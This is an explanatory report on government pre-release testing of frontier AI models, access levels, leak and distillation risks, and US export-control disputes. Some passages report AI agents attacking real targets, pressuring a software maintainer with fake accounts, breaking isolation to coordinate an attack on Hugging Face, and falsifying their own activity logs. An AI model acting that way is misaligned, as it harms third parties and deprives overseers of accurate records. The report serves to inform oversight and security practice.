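# Security and confidentiality barriers to sharing pre-release AI models with more governments

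## Which governments test AI models before release, and what access means

Pre-release access lets a government or another outside tester examine an AI model before its developer releases it. The practice concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. In late 2026, two governments test such models before release more or less routinely. The United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers, whereas the European Union has a law. Most other governments have neither and get access to new models only when the public does.

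The American arrangement covers the most developers. In May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said that it had renegotiated its earlier ones (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Outsiders cannot check the terms. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

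British access has been less steady. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and the model's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes sections on the institute's evaluations. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Trump administration dropped its objection to British testing in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a Telegraph report. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Two days later, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). His review covers a section on AISI's testing, which suggests that Anthropic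 had given the institute access again before launch.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only tester with a statutory right to examine models. The AI Act entitles it to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Yet developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute.

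### What a tester does with a model

Much of the testing looks for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such test, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and its builders had not deliberately added a way in. AISI tested whether a model could find a route of attack on its own and then exploit it, and both Astra models did. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result shows what the models can do but is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with them.

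Testers also want to know what a model tends to do, because a model may be able to attack a network but never do so unasked. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and watched for attacks that the exercise did not permit, including supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the whole setting, so the model could not affect a real computer. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). This result comes from a simulation with the cyber filters off, and the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

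Testers also probe a model's safeguards, and timing matters most for these tests. The best-documented recent case comes from outside government. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters, called classifiers, around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the biological classifiers off, an early version hardly ever refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

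The flaw alone would not have exposed the public, because every version with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. But one of the two layers was nearly absent on that task, and the developer could repair it while the model had no public users. After release, someone else could find the same gap before the developer repairs it. A developer can still change a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download.

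Testing a model before release does not certify that it is safe. According to RUSI's commentary, developers themselves concede that many evaluations are weak, because the tasks are often harmless stand-ins for the real danger and scores change with the software tools around the model. Real users also do things that no tester thought of, which is why CAISI's agreements provide for assessment after release as well. Testers do not necessarily have a say in the launch either. When the British government set up its institute, it stated that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Pre-release access therefore gives a government early knowledge and a chance to persuade the developer, which are valuable when it must defend hospitals and power grids against whatever the model makes possible, but it does not give the government control over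 the release.

### How deep access goes

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Most of the fear about sharing models concerns the weights, but a tester may never have access to them.

Researchers distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and receives answers, usually over an internet connection to the developer's own computers, where the weights stay. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or some ability to adjust them. White-box access gives the tester the model's weights and full details of its design and training. Deeper access lets a tester find out more about why a model behaves as it does, but it also means more could leak or be stolen. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued that the black-box access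 companies offered voluntarily might not be enough for thorough evaluation. RUSI's researchers expect testers to need more access as models become more sophisticated. How much access is enough remains unsettled, and the EU's code of practice for developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Access also depends on which version of the model the tester receives. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to answer, a tester learns little about what it could do for someone who had broken its safeguards. SecureBio worked with several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with the biological classifiers off and one with neither layer of biological protection.

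Depth of access and strength of safeguards vary independently, and they affect risk in different ways. A tester with black-box access to a version without safeguards has no weights for a thief to steal, but anyone who obtained the tester's login could ask the model questions that the public version would refuse. White-box access is dangerous even when the model has every safeguard, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

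### Testing a model and being a customer for it

News reports tend to use "access" for several arrangements, and this confusion affects any judgement about which governments have it. AISI had pre-release access to GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it received the model before the public did in order to study it. In a restricted release, a developer supplies a finished model only to chosen organisations, for their own use and not mainly for testing. Public access is what any customer gets.

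Anthropic's current models illustrate the last two because they share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to everyone. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work must apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An organisation that receives Mythos may use it to find security flaws in its own software. It learns something about the model along the way, but it is using the model rather than testing it.

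Either arrangement can exist without the other. In September 2026 Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to AISI, which had tested its predecessors. A government could just as easily test a model that no company in its country may use. A headline about a country's "access to Mythos" therefore doesn't establish whether its government has tested a model, because it may mean only that the country's banks are using one.

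American policy has further blurred the line between testers and early customers. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, followed by supply to "trusted partners" before general release. RUSI objects that such labels are political designations used in place of technical ones. "Trusted partner" could mean a tester with a version stripped of its safeguards or a company with an early subscription.

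### From Bletchley to the institutes

Government testing of unreleased models goes back to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a general declaration on the risks of AI. The next day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed on testing. Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral is French, and the rest are American or American-owned. The governments were the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, together with the EU. Neither China nor India was part of the agreement.

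The parties agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment, and that each government would build its own capacity to run the tests. By mid-2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore had founded AI safety institutes, and the EU had given similar work to its AI Office. France, Germany, Italy and Australia had yet to announce a dedicated body. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a network to exchange findings. Even the closest partners, the British and American institutes, planned their joint exercises on models that were already open to the public.

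A government on the Bletchley list could negotiate with developers for access, but it had no right to any particular model. Each institute still had to persuade each developer.

### What stands in the way

Developers and governments regularly cite several barriers to having more institutes test unreleased models. The most obvious is that the model could leak, through theft of its weights or some other way of copying what it can do. Testing can also expose trade secrets. A white-box tester sees how a company designs and trains its models, and even a black-box tester learns how good the next product is before competitors or investors do. The OECD essay adds that findings about a model's abilities can affect national security, so the test results need protection too.

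Uneven security among testers is another barrier, because a developer that trusts one institute's defences has no reason to trust another's. Even a leading institute can fail to contain a model. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that in July, models under test in its own cyber evaluations acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, and AISI has since tightened its test environments and monitoring. The incident shows that a tester has to contain a model as well as guard it, though it is not evidence of leakage, because nobody stole a model. A newer institute with less money would find both containing and guarding a model harder.

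The fourth barrier is a lack of legal agreements. A developer that hands over secrets wants an enforceable promise about who may see them, and a government that shares classified findings wants the same from other governments. The institutes' legal mandates also differ, with some leaning towards national security and the EU's towards regulation, which complicates exchanges between them. Many governments also lack the staff to test models, since public institutes compete with AI companies for the same engineers. That shortage limits what a government could do with access, but a developer worried about its secrets would hesitate to share a model even with a government that had the staff.

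In 2026, control by the developer's home government became a fifth barrier. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. That order concerned the use of finished models. The White House's request in September extended the same kind of control to testing by AISI, the foreign institute with the longest record of such work. The official who explained the request to Politico said the United States wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, an objection that neither tighter security at AISI nor a better contract with Anthropic would have met.

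## What a tester could leak: stolen models, copied abilities and trade secrets

Developers worried about outside testers well before the White House began deciding who could test first. Anything a tester can see or use may be stolen from the tester. RUSI convened a taskforce to study the problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on the taskforce's three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and on separate consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and AI company staff.

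The study has two limitations for governments. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the study, although the paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. The study also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators. A government institute may be better protected than a start-up, but it may also attract more determined spies. Much of the analysis still applies to governments, because what can leak depends mainly on what the tester can access and much less on who pays the tester.

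### Seven risks and the evidence for them

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. In model theft, an adversary obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. In capability reconstruction, the adversary learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar. In model manipulation, someone with deep access changes the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger or removing its safety training. A safety bypass, or jailbreak, gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, without changing the model.

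The other three risks are accidental exposure of sensitive files, theft of a tester's passwords or digital keys, and access that stays open after the contract has ended, all of which are familiar from ordinary office security. The paper treats what a thief might do next, such as running cyberattacks with the model, as an outcome of the seven risks rather than a separate risk.

Each category comes with a real example, but hardly any of the examples involve a tester. The closest is LLaMA, a language model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with weak protections. But someone had to upload the file, so the leak was accidental only on Meta's side. Once outsiders hold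 the weights, any one of them can make the model public.

The misuse of stolen credentials is also well documented, though in other parts of the software industry. In August 2025 Google's security researchers reported that hackers had stolen login tokens belonging to a chatbot made by the firm Salesloft and used them to copy large volumes of customer data from Salesforce, a business software service that the chatbot connected to. A stolen evaluator's login would give access to an unreleased model in much the same way.

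The example for lingering access is weaker. A contractor working with Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone, but there is no evidence that anybody misused it. Leaving a folder public is also a different failure from leaving an account active after a contract ends.

Manipulation of a model by a tester remains a hypothetical danger. The paper's example is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, but its maker retrained a model that was already free to download and needed no privileged access. Laboratory work has shown that hidden triggers can survive later safety training. But a tester who retrains a separate copy does not affect the model the public uses. Harm would arise only if the altered copy got into the developer's product, or if the tester could change the version that the developer meant to release.

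Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are theoretical and that companies disclose few incidents. The public record contains no wave of leaks through testers, but with so little disclosure, one might have happened without appearing there.

### How access and risk combine

The paper's core is a matrix that rates eight kinds of access against the seven risks and the outcome of harmful use. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. A dash means the combination is unrated.

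| Kind of access | Model theft | Loss of know-how | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
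| Configuration settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

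These ratings describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. They are based on research, reported incidents and the judgement of the workshop participants, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, with four high ratings in the paper's matrix. The paper names questions and answers, along with evaluation results, as the least risky overall. The matrix doesn't fully support this, because questions and answers have one high rating, for safety bypass, while configuration settings have none. Since looking for jailbreaks is part of a tester's job, that rating seems to reflect the risk that a working jailbreak leaks before the developer has fixed the flaw.

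Evaluation results have a high rating for accidental exposure. A report on which attacks succeeded against an unreleased model is useful even to an attacker who has never had access to the model, so every ministry that receives such a report needs to protect it.

### Stealing the weights

A large model's size gives it some protection against theft, because the file takes time to copy. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte. Copying it over a connection that carries one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A defender who limits outgoing traffic to that rate has more than a week to notice the theft. At a hundred megabytes a second, which a gigabit connection can carry, the same copy takes less than three hours. Someone who can plug a drive into the right machine can copy the file without using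 the network.

Most developers have publicly promised to protect their models' weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Eleven include measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights; the exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. Developers usually promise to protect a model against more sophisticated thieves as its dangerous abilities pass set thresholds. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of any model that crosses its "High" threshold.

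Developers wrote these policies themselves, and all twelve provide for later changes, so they are weak guarantees, but they help explain how developers behave towards testers. A company that has promised to protect its weights from well-equipped thieves cannot keep that promise if it puts a copy on a tester's less secure server. All twelve policies also contain some commitment to accountability, in several cases through outside oversight. The easiest way for a developer to keep both promises is to let outsiders query the model without giving them the weights.

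### Copying a model by asking it questions

A tester who can only ask a model questions can still copy some of its abilities without obtaining the terabyte file of weights. The tester can do this by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. The distilled model is an imperfect copy, but it may acquire abilities that took the original developer far more time and money to create. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

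The dispute began in earnest in January 2025, when OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used automated queries to distil its models. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged misuse of a service open to customers, not a break-in.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contained much more specific accusations. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces the material needed to train a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,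 MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The three US agencies said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the Chinese government probably knew. China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

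The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. It explained that it identified the culprits through network addresses, account data that matched named staff and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, but outsiders cannot inspect that evidence. A reader can doubt how much the Chinese models gained from Claude and still accept the narrower point that matters for testing, which is that outputs are worth stealing and easy to move.

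A limit on outgoing traffic that makes the theft of weights slow and conspicuous does almost nothing to stop distillation, because the text involved is so much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that an average exchange contains 8,000 bytes of text, roughly two or three pages. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would then total 1.2 gigabytes. The connection in the earlier example, which would take 11.6 days to send the weights, could send those exchanges in 20 minutes and all 16 million exchanges in about a day and a half.

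The campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe went through customer accounts and resellers, so a ban on outside testing would have stopped none of them. Once a model is on sale, a would-be copier has easier ways to reach it than infiltrating a government institute. A tester's login offers more than a customer account in only three cases. It works before release, when no customer can query the model. It may reach a version without safeguards, whose answers would teach a copy what the public version refuses to explain. With grey-box access, it may also give the model's raw reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, both of which carry more information than the finished answer.

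A dishonest tester would also be hard to spot. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts focused on a few valuable abilities. A thorough evaluation of a model's hacking skills could look much the same. A developer would have to exempt its testers from the usual alarms or learn to tell the two apart.

A leak can also happen when the tester is honest. Martindale says buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent than direct attacks. A testing institute's archive of transcripts already holds such conversations, and a thief who copied it would not need to question the model.

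### Trade secrets

Know-how can leak even when a model's weights and outputs do not. In the best-known prosecution, the US Justice Department announced an expanded indictment in February 2025 that charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the charges, he took information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Hurel and colleagues use the case to illustrate capability reconstruction, but note that the available details do not show whether anyone built a copy.

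The man was an insider with a staff pass. Most outside testers would never have access to such material, because they need to know what a model does and seldom need to know how the data centre is laid out. White-box testing is the exception. In the matrix, only training data is rated high for loss of know-how.

Other recent exposures also began close to the developers. In September 2026 someone offered source code from the French company Mistral for sale. The code closely resembled material from a leak in May, and Mistral denied a fresh breach, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos through a security lapse that left details of the model in an openly accessible database. Testers can still leak secrets, but those secrets are already at some risk from a developer's own staff, contractors and mistakes, so a new tester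 should be judged by how much risk it would add.

### What the taskforce would have testers and developers do

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. It can guard against theft of the model's weights by keeping them in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that protects data even from other software on the same machine, and in a setting from which nobody can export files. It can guard against distillation by restricting the tester's connection to the task at hand and reviewing the pattern of questions. Logins should require a hardware key and expire automatically.

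Most of the procedures and all of the contract terms are joint responsibilities. Testers would screen their staff, log their sessions, store transcripts under agreed rules and destroy data when the work ends. A contract would bar them from collecting outputs in ways suited to distillation and require them to report any breach. They would undergo a security assessment before receiving any access.

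Much of this is standard practice in cybersecurity, so a new institute would not have to invent it. However, the paper lists no controls under the heading of manipulation, the main danger of the access it considers riskiest. A few of its measures against jailbreaks would help, such as retraining the model only in a sealed environment. The paper also offers no data on how well the controls work, and recommends that developers and evaluators start collecting it.

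Some of the contract terms would also fit governments badly. A company can insist on inspecting a start-up that wants its business, but a foreign ministry or security agency may refuse to open its systems to an American firm. The firm would also struggle to sue a foreign state for breach of contract. The technical measures work better with governments because the developer controls them itself.

### Why one weak tester matters so much

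Even with good controls, each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. If each tester has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of two testers leaks that year is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With twelve testers, it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%.

If one of the twelve instead has poor defences and a 20% risk, the total becomes 1 − (0.98¹¹ × 0.80), or about 36%. That single tester contributes as much risk as the eleven careful ones together. A developer may therefore decline to share a model with a thirteenth government because it cannot tell whether that government's risk is 2% or 20%, rather than because thirteen testers are too many.

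These figures are invented, and the public record is too thin to supply real ones. The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. If all twelve careful testers use the same software, and a flaw in it is the only thing that could expose them, they leak together or not at all, and the yearly chance of any leak is 2%. If leaks never coincide, the individual risks add up to 24%. The true figure must lie between those limits. If one of the twelve is the weak tester, the limits are 20% and 42%. The total therefore depends heavily on how the leaks are related, but it can't be lower than the weakest tester's own risk.

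A leak in one place can also make a leak elsewhere more likely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes how a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. An intelligence service could do this more deliberately by studying the list of testers and starting with the one that looks easiest to breach.

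The Mythos case concerns a restricted release to about 40 companies, not testing by governments. The reports describe unauthorised use of the model but no theft of its weights. Anthropic found no evidence that the access had gone beyond a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. The case is still a useful guide to what happens when more people are given access. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must have got in already, but he was guessing from how easily the chat group had done so.

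Lindner's point suggests that it is better to count the people and suppliers with access than the number of institutes. Six people in a locked room may be a smaller risk than one large agency with several hundred users and a dozen suppliers.

The calculations also do not distinguish between kinds of leak. Twelve black-box testers could lose a login, an archive of transcripts or a list of weaknesses, but not the weights. The developer can cancel a login within minutes and perhaps repair the weaknesses, but it cannot take back stolen weights. A 21.5% chance of a leak would therefore call for different decisions about whom to admit, depending on whether testers could lose a password or the model itself.

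### Keeping the model in

So far the danger has come from people, but a tester also has to contain the model itself. Hurel and colleagues mention that a model may misbehave but largely set this aside. They published in May 2026, before two incidents that summer made the problem hard to ignore.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the larger incident, which happened in July during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's agents. These are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of some records of their own activity. Such logs are a standard security control, but they are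 less useful if the model under test can alter them.

In the same month, models that AISI was testing acted against real people in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure their full capabilities, so no model broke out of its sandbox. The institute's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped everything within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran.

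Faulty tests contributed to both incidents. Many of OpenAI's agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and in some of AISI's runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that this was true of its task. Better test design would have helped, but AISI saw the behaviour even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

The two incidents raise the standard for new testers. An institute could meet every requirement for passwords, staff screening and transcript storage and still not notice until the fourth day that a model had started writing to strangers.

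## The United States: the first look, and a say in who comes next

The US government tests unreleased AI models under agreements that began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs with the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, according to MeriTalk. The institute kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts, although observers had expected the renamed body to turn from safety towards speeding up AI development. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

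### What CAISI's agreements provide

A spokesperson told Axios that the two early agreements continue under updated memoranda of understanding. NIST attributes the changes to directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to the administration's AI Action Plan. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions rather than bind them as a contract would, so a developer could probably withdraw without being sued.

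By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many models CAISI tested before launch. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can compare a model's answers with secret information, for instance about weapons or weaknesses in government networks, that they could never enter over an ordinary connection to a company's servers. A classified setting also protects the model, but it excludes foreign colleagues without the right clearance, and CAISI may be unable to share results that draw on secret material.

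People outside CAISI also see the models. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. They bring knowledge that a standards agency lacks, but involving them also means that more people could leak something, and the versions they see often have reduced safeguards or none.

The public knows almost nothing about how the agreements protect secrets. NIST's announcement mentions "information-sharing" but contains no confidentiality terms, such as how long CAISI may keep transcripts, which agencies may read its findings or whether it may pass them to an allied institute. A government that wanted to offer developers the same protection the United States does would have no published text to copy.

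### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) 60 days to build that process.

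The process begins with a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities. The departments must set a threshold on it, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models qualify. The order lists the officials the director should consult, but none is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer cannot work out its model's result in advance, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

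Everything the developer does is voluntary. It can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside organisations receive the model, which may be before the public does, although news reports tend to describe it as 30 days before release. A developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 October would give the government access on 1 September at the earliest, and the order sets no date for general release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

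The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, aiming to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not mention foreign governments, so it neither admits nor excludes them. It is more specific about American recipients, directing the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

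The order also addresses several of developers' fears about outside testers. It makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure, and on how the government may use what it receives. It leaves those requirements to be set in the framework. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so if an agency leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would need another law or a separate contract to sue on.

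Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Several law firms doubted that the process would remain voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the review periods and the partner tier could become something companies had to accept. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says that companies that do so may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

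### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, before the voluntary framework had been written, the Commerce Department turned to compulsory powers. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public. It had also released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its restricted release for finding and fixing software flaws.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a narrower way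 round the safeguards, and the government learned of it.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at the company who said that a caller at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no further details. A letter from Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., Fable's users had lost access.

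The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it or transferring it within a country. According to News Times (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report on the letter, the requirement extended to any foreign national anywhere, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Legally, this was a licensing requirement, not a ban, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no licence, so that evening it had the same effect as a ban.

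Anthropic then had to determine its users' nationalities, but it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to do so in real time. An internet address may show that a customer is in Texas, but not whether they are American or a German on a work visa. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides described the flaw very differently. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found a few vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an attack. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

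Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). They also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark relayed by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the administration had used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said Anthropic had declined to fix the flaw. The administration may also have acted out of fear that China had access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, but Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their talks about the flaw.

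Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but it named the models that could do the same things, and outsiders can run most of them. The government published no technical evidence. Anthropic's account of what Amazon's demonstration contained is therefore better supported. Officials may still have had reason to worry about what else the same technique might make possible, and the company may have dismissed them too quickly.

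Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right in the letter to change the list "at any time".

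On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the government's own testers, at CAISI, found both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order extraordinarily strong.

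Even after the export controls ended, not everyone regained access to Mythos. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the other Glasswing members, including the foreign ones.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would give "designated government partners" expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff to help the testers and a large allocation of computing power. It made these promises only to the United States, so after the dispute American testers could expect to learn more about a new model than before, while foreign testers had gained nothing.

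### How showing something becomes exporting it

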